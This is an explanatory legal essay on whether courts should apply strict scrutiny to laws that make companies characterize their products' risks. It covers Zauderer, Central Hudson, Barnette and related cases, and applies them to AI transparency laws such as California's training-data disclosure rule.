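# Should courts apply strict scrutiny when government makes companies call their products risky? The First Amendment argument and frontier AI

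## How American law reviews statements that government forces companies to make

Federal law requires companies to provide food labels, securities registrations and disclosures in prescription drug advertisements. Some laws go further and make a company state that its own product or practice is risky or harmful, or judge how risky it is. Such a statement, like the warning on a cigarette pack, is a compelled risk characterization. State and local governments have also required warnings about sugary drinks, cell phone radiation and the weedkiller glyphosate, and legislators have begun to write disclosure laws for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies often challenge these laws in court as violations of free speech. Some of their lawyers, along with libertarian scholars and advocacy groups, argue that judges should hold nearly every compelled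 risk characterization to strict scrutiny, the hardest test in constitutional law, which few statutes survive.

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech, and the Supreme Court reads it as also protecting a right to stay silent. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943) the Court ruled that public schools could not force children to salute the flag, and in *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) that New Hampshire could not force drivers to display the motto "Live Free or Die" on their license plates. Companies can invoke the same right. But a law that compels speech can still be constitutional, as the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research office of Congress, explains in its survey of commercial disclosure rules. A judge weighs the government's reasons under one of three tests, which differ in how good those reasons must be, and the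 choice of test decides most cases.

### Strict scrutiny and the Central Hudson test

Courts start from strict scrutiny when a law dictates what someone must say, because such a law regulates speech by its content. They presume that the law is unconstitutional, and the government must prove that it is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests". Branum (2025), in *First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap*, a guide for legislators from the Center for Democracy & Technology, explains that to be narrowly tailored, a disclosure requirement must be the least restrictive way to reach the goal. Even a law with an excellent purpose therefore fails if the legislature could have served that purpose while compelling less speech.

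In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that required professional fundraisers, when asking for donations, to disclose what percentage of the donations they had collected in the previous year went to charities. Although the percentage was a fact, the Court applied strict scrutiny because charitable appeals are fully protected speech. It noted that the state could publish the fundraisers' financial reports itself.

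Speech that sells things gets less protection. The Supreme Court has defined commercial speech narrowly, as speech that does "no more than propose a commercial transaction", and also more broadly, as expression "related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience". How far the category stretches beyond advertising is a fight of its own. The test for it comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). During the fuel shortage of 1973, New York's utility regulator had ordered electric companies to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity, and it kept the ban after the shortage eased. The Court laid down four steps for judging such a rule:

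1. The speech must concern lawful activity and must not be misleading. If it fails here, the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. The government's interest must be substantial.
3. The rule must directly advance that interest. "Ineffective or remote" support is not enough.
4. The rule must be no more extensive than the interest requires.

The justices accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest, but they struck down the ban because it also covered advertising for electrical services that would have saved energy overall.

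Lawyers call this intermediate scrutiny. A "substantial" interest is a lower bar than a "compelling" one, and in *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989) the Court explained that the fourth step requires a reasonable fit between the rule and its goal, not the least restrictive rule possible. The *Central Hudson* opinion gave two reasons for letting government regulate the content of commercial speech. Sellers know their products and markets well enough to check their own claims, and the profit motive makes regulation less likely to deter them from speaking. The first reason applies better to a company that must state a fact about its own product than to one that must predict a harm nobody has yet measured.

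### A lawyer's advertisement in Ohio

*Central Hudson* concerned a ban. Five years later, the justices had to decide how to treat a state's requirement that a seller say more. The case involved Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio. In the spring of 1982, he advertised in 36 Ohio newspapers, offering to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, in return for a share of whatever they recovered. The advertisement included the sentence "If there is no recovery, no legal fees are owed by our clients." More than 200 people got in touch, and he filed lawsuits for 106 women.

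The promise was true but incomplete. Lawyers use "fees" to mean what a client pays the lawyer and "costs" to mean the other expenses of a lawsuit. The advertisement did not mention that a client who lost would still owe costs. Ohio's disciplinary office charged Zauderer over this omission, his use of a drawing of the device, and his offer of legal advice in print. The state's highest court publicly reprimanded him.

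In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the parts of the reprimand that rested on the drawing and the advice but upheld the part about costs. Zauderer had argued that Ohio should have to justify a forced addition to his advertisement exactly as it would a ban. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, disagreed. He reasoned that the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because the information is useful to consumers, so a seller's interest in withholding a fact about his own services is "minimal". White distinguished the case from *Barnette*, the flag salute case, because Ohio was trying to prescribe only "what shall be orthodox in commercial advertising".

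Under the test from the opinion, the required statement must be "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms on which the service is available. The requirement must be reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing consumer deception, and it must not be unjustified or so burdensome that it discourages sellers from advertising at all. The government need not show that it had no less restrictive option, it may address a problem piecemeal, and it needs no survey to prove a risk of deception that is obvious. Lower courts generally treat this test as close to rational basis review, the undemanding standard for ordinary economic regulation, under which a law stands if it is a rational way to address the problem.

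Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought the majority had overstated the difference between making a seller speak and stopping him from speaking. He would have held Ohio to the *Central Hudson* standard. The disagreement persisted, partly because the facts were so favorable to the state. The missing sentence concerned the lawyer's own terms of business, and its truth was easy to check. It completed an advertisement he had chosen to run and corrected a false impression the advertisement had created. A health warning on a product whose maker has misled nobody lacks at least that last feature.

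Judges disagree about when *Zauderer* applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes a broad reading in which *Zauderer* governs required commercial disclosures generally, whether the state aims to prevent deception or protect health, and *Central Hudson* governs restrictions on commercial speech. Courts that took this view have applied *Zauderer*'s lenient test to warnings about cigarettes, sugar and cell phone radiation. Other courts treat *Zauderer* as an exception to *Central Hudson*, which applies whenever the exception's conditions aren't met. A minority of judges, and many of the businesses that sue, would limit the lenient test to disclosures that correct misleading commercial speech. The word "uncontroversial" in *Zauderer* received little attention until the Supreme Court relied on it in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about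 pregnancy clinics.

### The order in which a court asks its questions

For statements that a company must make directly to the public, the path through the tests is, in the words of the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), "fairly well-settled". The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states, so it hears many of the cases about technology companies. A judge begins with strict scrutiny as the default and asks whether the compelled speech is commercial. If it is not, strict scrutiny applies and the government will probably lose. If it is, the judge asks whether the statement is purely factual and uncontroversial. A statement that qualifies gets the *Zauderer* test, at least from courts that read the case broadly, and one that does not gets *Central Hudson*. (Some disclosures never enter this sequence,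 because they are an incidental part of regulating conduct. The Supreme Court has explained in those terms why states may require doctors to describe a procedure's risks to a patient.)

If a company proves that a required warning is controversial, it escapes *Zauderer*, but under the present rules courts then apply intermediate scrutiny rather than strict scrutiny, and some laws survive that test. To get strict scrutiny, the company must also persuade the court that the warning is not commercial speech, or persuade the Supreme Court to stop giving commercial speech less protection than other speech. The Congressional Research Service notes that some justices have shown interest in doing that.

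Branum's guide gives the example of a law that makes the seller of a subscription chatbot tell users that AI generates the responses and that they may contain errors. The notice describes a product to the people who pay for it, so on most readings it is commercial speech. It is factual, and hardly anyone disputes it. It adds only one line of text and keeps customers from misunderstanding what they have bought, so the law survives under *Zauderer*. If a judge thought *Zauderer* did not apply because the company had never misled anyone, the state would have to show under *Central Hudson* that the notice directly serves a substantial interest in informing customers and requires no more than that interest needs. A short notice has a fair chance of meeting that test. If the judge instead held that the notice was not commercial speech, the state would need a compelling interest and would have to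 explain why it could not publicize the point itself, and the law would probably fail.

California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of the data on which they trained their systems, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the federal trial judge, Jesus Bernal, started from strict scrutiny but then found the summaries likely to be commercial speech, because they help the public compare models on the market. He was also inclined to think them factual and uncontroversial. He nevertheless declined to use *Zauderer*, because the law had so little to do with misleading advertising, and turned to *Central Hudson*. He did not decide whether the law passed that test, because it was too early in the case to say whether California had required more than it needed.

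Judges who apply the same test can still reach different results. Oregon requires drug makers that sharply raise certain prices to report their costs, their profits and the factors behind the increase to a state agency, which posts most of the information online. The trial judge in *Stolfi* considered the subject too controversial for *Zauderer*, applied *Central Hudson* and struck the requirement down. On appeal, two of the three judges applied *Central Hudson* and upheld it. The third, Carlos Bea, concluded that a company's explanation of its pricing strategy is not commercial speech and that requiring one fails strict scrutiny. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether it should hear the case. In *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, Morgan (2026) takes the request as a hopeful sign for the drug makers, whom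 his organization, the Washington Legal Foundation, supports. xAI had already filed a brief supporting the drug makers.

Courts usually review a requirement to file a report only with a regulator more leniently than a requirement to make a public statement. They reason that tax returns, accident reports and securities filings serve ordinary regulation and do not tie the company to a viewpoint. The Ninth Circuit wrote that this leniency ends when the report must contain an opinion on a contested political question, such as which online content harms children.

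### What a preliminary injunction decides

Judge Bernal could stop where he did because xAI had asked him for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a law while the lawsuit goes on. Most recent rulings on compelled disclosure concern such orders, because lawsuits take years and companies may have to publish the disclosures much sooner. To get the order, a company must show that it is likely to win the lawsuit and that it will suffer harm in the meantime that a later victory could not repair. The judge decides quickly, often before either side has gathered much evidence. Granting the order is therefore a prediction that the law will be struck down, while denying it means only that the company has not yet shown enough to block the law.

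The March 2026 xAI ruling clearly illustrates the difference. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that the company would prevail on its First Amendment claim but, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) recounts, no "likelihood of success on the merits". Part of the problem was xAI's evidence, which Bernal criticized for its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A fuller record could change the result. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). An appeals court at this stage also decides only who is likely to win, but what it writes about which test applies can bind trial judges in later cases.

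A court can also block part of a disclosure program and leave the rest in force. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce challenged two California climate disclosure laws on First Amendment grounds. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to block either law in *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California keep requiring companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy. It temporarily blocked the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, as Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reported.

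## What separates a risk characterization from a plain fact

*Zauderer*'s lenient test covers only facts, so in most of these lawsuits the government calls the required statement a fact and the company calls it an opinion. A compelled risk characterization, in which a company must call its own product or practice risky or judge how risky it is, is easy to confuse with other things that governments make companies publish. Required statements come in five kinds, and not all of them are risk characterizations:

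- A plain fact about the product. A federal rule made companies label cuts of meat with the animal's country of origin.
- Publication of a policy the company already has. California's Assembly Bill 587, passed in 2022, makes large social media companies post their terms of service, including how users can flag content and what the company may then do about it.
- A scripted warning, whose words the government writes and the company must display as its own. The town of North Hempstead, New York, ordered a utility company to post signs on its poles about the dangers of the chemicals in the treated wood.
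- A compelled self-assessment, in which the company must form and publish its own judgment of a risk, in categories the government has chosen. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, also from 2022, told online businesses to assess eight ways in which their services might harm children, though the reports went only to the state.
- An attributed warning, which names a public body as its source. Under a 1988 federal law, containers of alcohol sold in the United States carry a label that begins "According to the Surgeon General, women should not drink alcoholic beverages during pregnancy".

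Scripted warnings and self-assessments are risk characterizations, but a meat label or a posted policy is not, because it leaves readers to decide whether anything is dangerous. The alcohol label is harder to classify because the company displays a judgment that a public official made.

The utility company strongly disputed the dangers that the North Hempstead signs described. According to *First Amendment Limits Government’s Power to Compel Commercial Speech* (Cohn and Ray, 2017), the court applied strict scrutiny because a sign on a pole does not propose a sale.

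### Why the line is hard to hold

A true fact can imply a judgment when a legislature singles it out. Vermont once made milk producers disclose that they had given their cows certain hormones. A shopper who sees only one farming practice mentioned on a carton may reasonably infer something is wrong with it. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 1996. It reasoned, as Cohn and Ray explain, that Vermont was satisfying consumers' curiosity, not protecting them from deception.

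Even the country-of-origin label on meat was challenged in court. In 2014 the full bench of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld it under *Zauderer* in *American Meat Institute v. U.S. Department of Agriculture*. Canada and Mexico also complained to the World Trade Organization that the label discriminated against imported livestock, and they won. Everyone agreed on where the animals came from, but they disagreed about whether shoppers should have a reason to care.

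A legislature can also phrase a judgment as a fact. The warning "contains a chemical known to cause cancer" looks like a report on ingredients, but the word "known" expresses a judgment about evidence that scientists may dispute. In the D.C. Circuit's *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), Judge Raymond Randolph pointed out that simply deleting "in the opinion of many experts" from a sentence turns an opinion into an assertion of fact.

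Randolph added that accepted facts can change. In 1977 an appeals court upheld a federal order against newspaper advertisements that said eating eggs does not raise cholesterol. In 2015 a federal advisory committee found no appreciable relationship between dietary cholesterol and blood cholesterol. Randolph asked, but did not answer, whether a court should judge a required statement by what people believed when the legislature passed the law, when an agency wrote the detailed rule, or at some later time.

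### "Not been found to be conflict free"

Randolph's case concerned a law meant to cut off money to armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and neighboring countries. The groups earned some of their money from trade in gold, tin, tantalum and tungsten. Congress passed the law in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms. The law and a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule required companies that issue securities to investigate where the minerals in their products came from. If a company used minerals from the region and could not show that they did not "directly or indirectly finance or benefit armed groups", it had to tell the SEC, and state on its own website, that the product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

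The National Association of Manufacturers objected on free speech grounds only to the phrase, not to investigating the minerals or listing the products. Two of the three judges agreed in April 2014 and reaffirmed that decision in August 2015 after reconsidering it in light of the meat label case.

Randolph, writing for the majority, held that *Zauderer* reaches only advertising and labels at the point of sale, so a yearly report on a website falls outside it. He did not decide whether strict scrutiny or *Central Hudson* applied, because he thought the requirement failed even *Central Hudson*. In case a higher court disagreed about *Zauderer*'s reach, he added that the requirement would fail under *Zauderer* too.

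The first reason was a lack of evidence. The SEC expected companies to spend $3 billion to $4 billion initially, but it could not quantify any benefit to the Congo. Congress had held no hearings on the law's likely effects before passing it, and some reports suggested that buyers were abandoning the region and leaving miners without work. This is the weaker part of the opinion because, as Randolph acknowledges in a footnote, the full court had just held that *Zauderer* does not require the government to prove that a disclosure will achieve its aim.

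His second reason was the wording. "Products and minerals do not fight conflicts," he wrote, repeating his 2014 opinion. He read "conflict free" as a metaphor that assigned moral responsibility for a war and made a company "confess blood on its hands", even if the company condemned the war. Congress had defined the term precisely, but that did not change his view. If a definition were enough, Randolph reasoned, the government could define "fair trade" or "environmentally sustainable" and force companies that rejected the definition to declare their goods unfair or unsustainable.

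Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented. He regarded the phrase as shorthand for a true statement that the manufacturers were willing to make at greater length. Companies could add an explanation, including that federal law required the phrase. He noted that a high calorie count also embarrasses a seller, yet nobody thinks requiring its disclosure is unconstitutional. He also found it odd that courts would apply the lenient test to a notice on every package but a harder one to the same notice in a single yearly report.

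Srinivasan's point about packages is difficult to answer, but his own evidence supports the other side on the wording. After the 2014 ruling, some companies reported in roughly the terms of the statutory definition and apparently did not object. The government could therefore get the same information to investors without the phrase. It lost a short, memorable label, which was the part that sounded like an accusation.

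The rest of the rule survived. After the first ruling, the SEC announced that no company had to describe its products as "DRC conflict free" (Mintz, *DC Circuit Court Reaffirms Earlier Decision Partially Invalidating Conflict Minerals Rule*, 2015). Companies still had to file reports by June 1, 2026 on the minerals they used in 2025, although the SEC does not enforce some of the investigation duties (Skadden, *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*, 2026). A bill introduced in January would repeal conflict minerals disclosure requirements (U.S. Congress, 2026). In June the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive them. Their letter cites a 2024 finding by the Government Accountability Office that the rule had not reduced violence in the Congo. The finding fits Randolph's doubts about the evidence, but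 it cannot show what effect the "conflict free" phrase would have had, because the rule had by then operated for a decade without it.

### California's reports on risks to children

Unlike the conflict minerals rule, which prescribed the wording, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required companies to answer questions in their own words. Before offering a new service that children were likely to use, a business had to report on whether the service's design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content", whether its algorithms or targeted advertising could harm them, whether it used features that prolong use, and on several similar matters. The business then had to write a timed plan to reduce or remove each risk before children got access. The state attorney general could demand the reports, which otherwise stayed confidential. Violations carried penalties of up to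 $7,500 per child.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith wrote for a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel that strict scrutiny applied and that the report requirement would probably fail it. California had argued that a company could estimate the chance of a child meeting harmful material without taking a position on what is harmful. Smith answered with the state's own example, a student who researches eating disorders for school and is then shown more material about them. The company cannot say whether that is a risk until it decides which material about eating disorders harms children. Its answer would be an opinion on a contested subject and, in Smith's view, would have little to do with selling anything. He saw the duty to reduce the risk as a further problem because it turned companies into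 censors for the state.

The First Amendment still applied to the reports even though they were confidential, because compelled speech can raise a constitutional problem even when only the government reads it. Smith also thought California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer content filters, teaching parents to use them, and enforcing existing criminal laws.

Smith objected to the reports because they required companies to assess the risk of children seeing disfavored speech. He wrote that a duty to measure and disclose certain other risks to the government "might not create a problem". He contrasted the reports with a California privacy rule that requires large data businesses to count consumers' requests to delete or correct personal information. He also left open whether the state could require reports limited to features that prolong use or to the collection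 of children's sensitive data. A company that must estimate how often its product fails, or how easily a thief could steal data from it, could not rely on this decision alone to challenge that duty.

After the case went back to the trial court, the same three judges heard a second appeal. In the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (March 2026), they lifted an injunction against the act as a whole but kept blocking the act's limits on data use and manipulative design as too vague. The report requirement was not part of that appeal and "remains enjoined". Both rulings concern preliminary injunctions, so no court has given a final answer.

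### Platforms' definitions of hate speech

Less than three weeks after the first *NetChoice* ruling, the same panel decided social media company X Corp.'s challenge to a different part of Assembly Bill 587. Besides posting their terms of service, large platforms had to report to the attorney general twice a year. They had to state whether their terms defined six kinds of content: hate speech or racism, extremism, misinformation, harassment, foreign political interference, and distribution of controlled drugs. If so, they had to supply the definitions and any policies on those subjects. They also had to report how many items had been flagged in each category, how many they had removed, and how often users had viewed the items. Omissions and misstatements carried penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

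None of this required a platform to call itself dangerous, so the reports were not risk characterizations in the strict sense. California regarded them as a way of publishing existing policies. A company that had no definition of hate speech could simply say so. The trial judge accepted the state's view, applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. Smith, who again wrote the opinion, acknowledged that a platform's existing terms may be commercial speech but held that its opinions about them are not. The law made a company "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State". A platform reporting under the heading of misinformation would in effect reveal whether it puts posts about election fraud in that category. Smith rejected the idea that a disclosure becomes commercial speech because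 customers might find it useful. On that theory, he wrote, a state could make a platform publish its managers' political affiliations.

Smith therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the reports could pass it. He suggested that the state might have asked platforms whether they moderate certain categories of content, without requiring definitions, or requested a sample of removed posts, though he did not say that either would be constitutional. He also distinguished laws in Texas and Florida that required platforms to disclose their moderation standards and general statistics without naming controversial topics.

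The distinction depends on who chooses the categories. A platform that publishes its own rules can use its own terms, but Assembly Bill 587 required it to sort those rules into the state's categories, which were mostly subjects on which Californians disagree. *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, approves of the ruling but treats factual disclosures about how platforms moderate obscenity and child pornography differently, because the First Amendment does not protect that material.

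Unlike *NetChoice*, this case has ended, because California settled. Goldman's *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law* quotes the state's concession that the disputed provisions violate the First Amendment "facially and as applied" to X Corp. The state agreed to pay the company $345,576 toward its costs, and X Corp. dropped its challenge to the rest of the law. The trial court entered final judgment in March 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The duty to post terms of service survived. X Corp. had not pursued its challenge to that duty on appeal, and the attorney general's office told Courthouse News that it would enforce what remained of the law.

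### A warning that quotes an agency

Suppose a law requires a product's label to name a public health agency and accurately report what the agency has concluded about the product. The argument for treating this as a plain fact is that the statement is true whether or not the agency is right, and anyone can check it against the agency's publications. If, as Randolph remarked, dropping "in the opinion of many experts" disguises an opinion as a fact, then restoring those words produces an accurate report of who believes what. Readers of the label also know that the conclusion is the government's, so the company is neither endorsing it nor admitting to anything.

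The argument that the label still compels the company to speak starts with *Hurley* (1995). In that case, the Supreme Court let the organizers of a Boston parade exclude a group whose message they did not want to carry. The Court wrote that the right to choose one's message covers "statements of fact the speaker would rather avoid". There is an exception for commercial advertising, but it covers only factual and uncontroversial information, and a legislature can mislead even when it quotes an agency accurately. It can choose the one agency that found a danger and ignore another that did not, or leave out the agency's own qualifications. Branum cautions that a Surgeon General's warning on a social media homepage, stating that the service harms children, may not qualify as factual or uncontroversial.

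The D.C. Circuit reads *Zauderer* as also requiring that the information concern the product or service being sold. Taken literally, the Surgeon General's opinion of wine is a fact about the Surgeon General. It tells buyers something about wine only if they treat the opinion as evidence that wine is dangerous, and Congress put it on the bottle so that they would. An attributed warning is therefore better understood as a risk characterization than as a plain fact. The attribution does weaken the company's complaint, because the company can now object only to carrying someone else's belief, not to professing one it does not hold.

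The conflict minerals case does not settle whether that remaining objection is enough. The SEC let companies explain where the phrase came from but did not require it, so a company that added nothing would have seemed to be speaking for itself. *Wooley*, the license plate case, supports the companies more. Few people would have thought that a New Hampshire driver wrote the motto on his state-issued plate, and the Supreme Court still ruled for him. But he was not selling anything, and the motto was not about a product.

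## The argument from Barnette that government may not prescribe opinion

In *Barnette*, a 1943 case about schoolchildren, the Supreme Court announced the principle that government may not prescribe opinion. George Maynard, the New Hampshire driver in *Wooley*, won in 1977 because of that principle, and companies that object to product warnings now invoke it too.

In January 1942, a month after the United States entered the Second World War, West Virginia's Board of Education ordered all public school teachers and pupils to salute the flag while reciting the Pledge of Allegiance. Schools had to expel any child who refused. The state then treated the child as unlawfully absent and could fine the parents up to $50 and jail them for up to 30 days. Jehovah's Witnesses read the Bible as forbidding them to bow to images, and they consider the flag an image. Some of their children were expelled for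 refusing to salute and threatened with being sent to reformatories. The U.S. Supreme Court had upheld a similar rule in 1940, but it overruled that decision in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943).

Justice Robert Jackson wrote for the majority that no official may dictate "what shall be orthodox in politics, nationalism, religion, or other matters of opinion" or make citizens profess it. This anti-orthodoxy principle rests on the view that in a democracy public opinion should control the government, so the government must not dictate public opinion. The children refused to salute the flag for religious reasons, but Jackson did not base the ruling on religion. He saw no need to ask whether their beliefs were sincere, because the state had no power to demand the salute from anyone. He left schools free to teach pupils about the flag and to make them study American history.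 Justice Frank Murphy, who joined the opinion, added that government may still compel speech when its essential operations require it, as when a court orders a witness to give evidence.

### The argument for companies

It takes several steps to get from a compulsory pledge to a warning on a package:

1. Government may not force anyone to profess a contested opinion. *Barnette* established this for a spoken pledge, and *Wooley* extended it to a printed motto.
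2. Where the evidence is in dispute, "this product is dangerous" is a contested opinion. If a judge calls it a fact instead, *Riley* and *Hurley* say that the right to stay silent covers unwelcome facts too.
3. Companies hold this right as well as people. The support comes from *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), a case about a utility's billing envelopes.
4. Therefore a law that makes a company call its product dangerous must pass strict scrutiny.

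### Whether displaying a warning means professing it

Few dispute that government may not make people profess opinions, but it is less clear that a company professes anything when it prints a legally required label.

*Wooley* helps the companies. Maynard objected to New Hampshire's license plate motto, "Live Free or Die", partly because he believed that life is more precious than freedom, and he covered the words with tape. The state prosecuted him three times in five weeks, and he spent 15 days in jail after refusing to pay his fines. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the state had turned his family's car into a "mobile billboard" for its ideology. The state argued that the motto helped police recognize passenger cars, but the pattern of letters and numbers on the plates already did that. The state also wanted to promote pride in its history, but the Court held that an interest in spreading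 an ideology cannot outweigh a person's right to refuse to help spread it.

The ruling has limits. The law applied only to noncommercial vehicles, and the Court distinguished the plates from coins that bear "In God We Trust" because people readily associate a car with its driver but do not display coins to the public.

Justice William Rehnquist argued in dissent that the First Amendment applies only when the state makes a person appear to be "asserting as true" the message, and that nobody understands a license plate that way. Defenders of product warnings can argue the same about labels, since shoppers know that cigarette makers did not volunteer the warning on the pack.

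Alan Chen, a law professor at the University of Denver, takes up this objection in *Compelled Speech and the Regulatory State* (2022). He uses the term "misattribution problem" for the danger that readers will credit the speaker with the government's views, and he thinks it is easy to solve. The companies that most dislike a message have the most reason to disown it, and they can usually print their own view beside it. A legislature can also identify the government as the source, as San Francisco did by ending its warning about sugary drinks with the words "This is a message from the City and County of San Francisco." The Ninth Circuit still ruled against the warning, but Chen points out that it did so because the warning was too burdensome, not because it was controversial.

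Attributing a warning to the government does not answer every objection in *Barnette*. Jackson noted that West Virginia might have been content for pupils to "simulate assent by words without belief", and he struck the rule down anyway. Classmates who watched a Jehovah's Witness child salute under threat of expulsion would hardly have thought the child sincere. However, the pledge begins with "I", while a warning label makes no claim about what its printer believes. A scripted warning that names no source can pass for the company's own statement, but if the warning is attributed, the company has only *Wooley*'s objection to making someone an unwilling courier for the state's message.

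### Whether danger is a matter of opinion

Jackson's list names politics, nationalism and religion before "other matters of opinion", and all three concern values and loyalties. Toxicology does not obviously belong with them, because whether a chemical causes tumors at a given dose does not depend on what anyone believes. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *Not Such a Fixed Star After All* (2019) that the *Barnette* majority saw no constitutional problem in making pupils state facts, and that the Court read the decision narrowly for three decades. On her account, this began to change in 1974, when the justices struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from politicians they had criticized. That decision rested on freedom of the press, and its majority opinion did not cite *Barnette*. In *Wooley*, the Court nevertheless combined the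 two cases into a general right to speak or stay silent.

*Riley* extended the protection against compelled opinions to compelled statements of fact. North Carolina had passed its disclosure law after learning that some professional fundraisers were keeping more than 80% of what they collected for charity. The state argued that making people disclose true facts does less harm than silencing them. Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, rejected this argument. Whether the state compels facts or opinions, he wrote, "either form of compulsion burdens protected speech". As an example, he imagined a law requiring anyone who favored a government project to begin every speech by stating the average cost overruns on similar projects.

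Chen objects that Brennan's example involves political advocacy, where being forced to state a fact undercuts the speaker's argument. He sees little ideology in disclosing what share of last year's donations reached a charity. Chen's criticism shows why the ruling was broader than necessary, but a more immediate difficulty for companies is that Brennan treated the fundraisers' appeals as fully protected speech because their commercial and charitable parts could not be separated. In footnotes, he added that the state has more room to compel disclosures in purely commercial speech, and that it could still make fundraisers reveal that they were professionals.

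*Hurley*, the Boston parade case, has a similar limit. The organizers could exclude a group of gay, lesbian and bisexual Irish Americans because a parade is a form of expression. The case involved no product and no duty to inform buyers, and the passage protecting speakers from having to state unwelcome facts makes an exception for commercial advertising. If a warning counts as commercial speech, then, *Riley* and *Hurley* do not protect a company from having to state a plain fact, so the company has to show that the warning is an opinion.

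It can do so in two ways. The first is to point to the word "dangerous". A toxicologist may estimate how many extra cancers a chemical will cause among a million users, but calling the chemical dangerous also requires deciding how many are too many. Chen accepts part of this. He would let courts look harder at a required statement whose wording "characterizes" a fact, and gives the example of a law that made doctors describe abortion as murder. Some of these judgments are hardly contested, however, such as the word "poison" on a bottle of cyanide.

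The second way is to point to gaps in the evidence. Lakier acknowledges that some claims could be proved false in principle but not with present knowledge. In her view, a government that compels someone to make such a claim "essentially requires speakers to assert a belief". Robert Post, a Yale law professor and one of the main critics of the companies' argument, makes a similar concession in *Compelled Commercial Speech* (2015). If the truth of a statement is seriously disputed, he writes, making a company publish it may amount to making the company take a side. He cites a federal judge who, in a 2011 ruling on San Francisco's required cell phone disclosures, considered it "a matter of opinion, not fact" whether phones cause cancer. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) similarly says that a later Berkeley notice misinforms buyers about a "likely nonexistent" cancer risk.

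None of these critics accepts that a company can create a dispute just by objecting. Chen imagines a federal rule requiring car manuals to say that most scientific evidence points to human activity, including driving gasoline vehicles, as a partial cause of climate change. Many Americans disbelieve this, but the evidence supports it. If public disbelief were enough to turn a finding into an opinion, government could not require a warning on any subject that had become political. Courts have argued over how much disagreement among experts would be enough when interpreting the word "uncontroversial" in *Zauderer*.

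Claims about AI also differ under Lakier's criterion. A developer can report how often its model gave dangerous instructions in a particular test, and someone else can repeat the test. No experiment today can settle whether future models could escape human control, so a statement that they could is closer to a belief than the test result is. It still differs from a creed, because events may eventually prove it wrong. A statement that society should therefore slow AI development is a political opinion and clearly falls within Jackson's list.

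### Whether a company has a conscience to protect

Pacific Gas & Electric had put its own newsletter in its billing envelopes for about six decades. California's utility regulator decided that the leftover space in the envelopes belonged to the customers, and it let a consumer group put its own material there four times a year. The group often opposed the company over electricity rates. The Supreme Court struck down the order by five votes to three, without a majority opinion. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for four justices, said that for companies as for individuals, the decision to speak includes "the choice of what not to say".

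The regulator had required the group to state that its messages were not the company's. Powell did not think this solved the problem, because the company would still feel pressure to reply, which he considered an injury in itself. This conflicts with Chen's view that a company's freedom to answer makes a compelled statement tolerable. Few required disclosures would survive if Powell's reasoning applied to all of them, but he wrote in a footnote that states keep "substantial leeway" to make businesses disclose information, and he cited *Zauderer*. California had gone too far by making a company carry the views of a hostile private group. The case therefore shows that companies have a right not to speak, but it does not show that a government warning about a company's own product violates that right.

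Other cases make the right harder to define. Volokh (2018), in *The Law of Compelled Speech*, asks how to reconcile the Court's decisions. The Court has let states require large shopping malls to admit people who want to speak there, and it has upheld a requirement that law schools admit military recruiters.

Rehnquist, dissenting in the envelope case, thought that *Barnette* and *Wooley* protected freedom of conscience, which a company cannot have. To credit a corporation with a mind for this purpose, he wrote, was "to confuse metaphor with reality". Chen argues that one fear about compulsory pledges, that people who recite them often enough will begin to believe them, cannot apply to a company, because it has no thoughts apart from those of the people who work for it. *The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) urges courts to revive the distinction between corporations and natural persons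 in speech cases, whatever they decide about corporate personhood in other areas of law.

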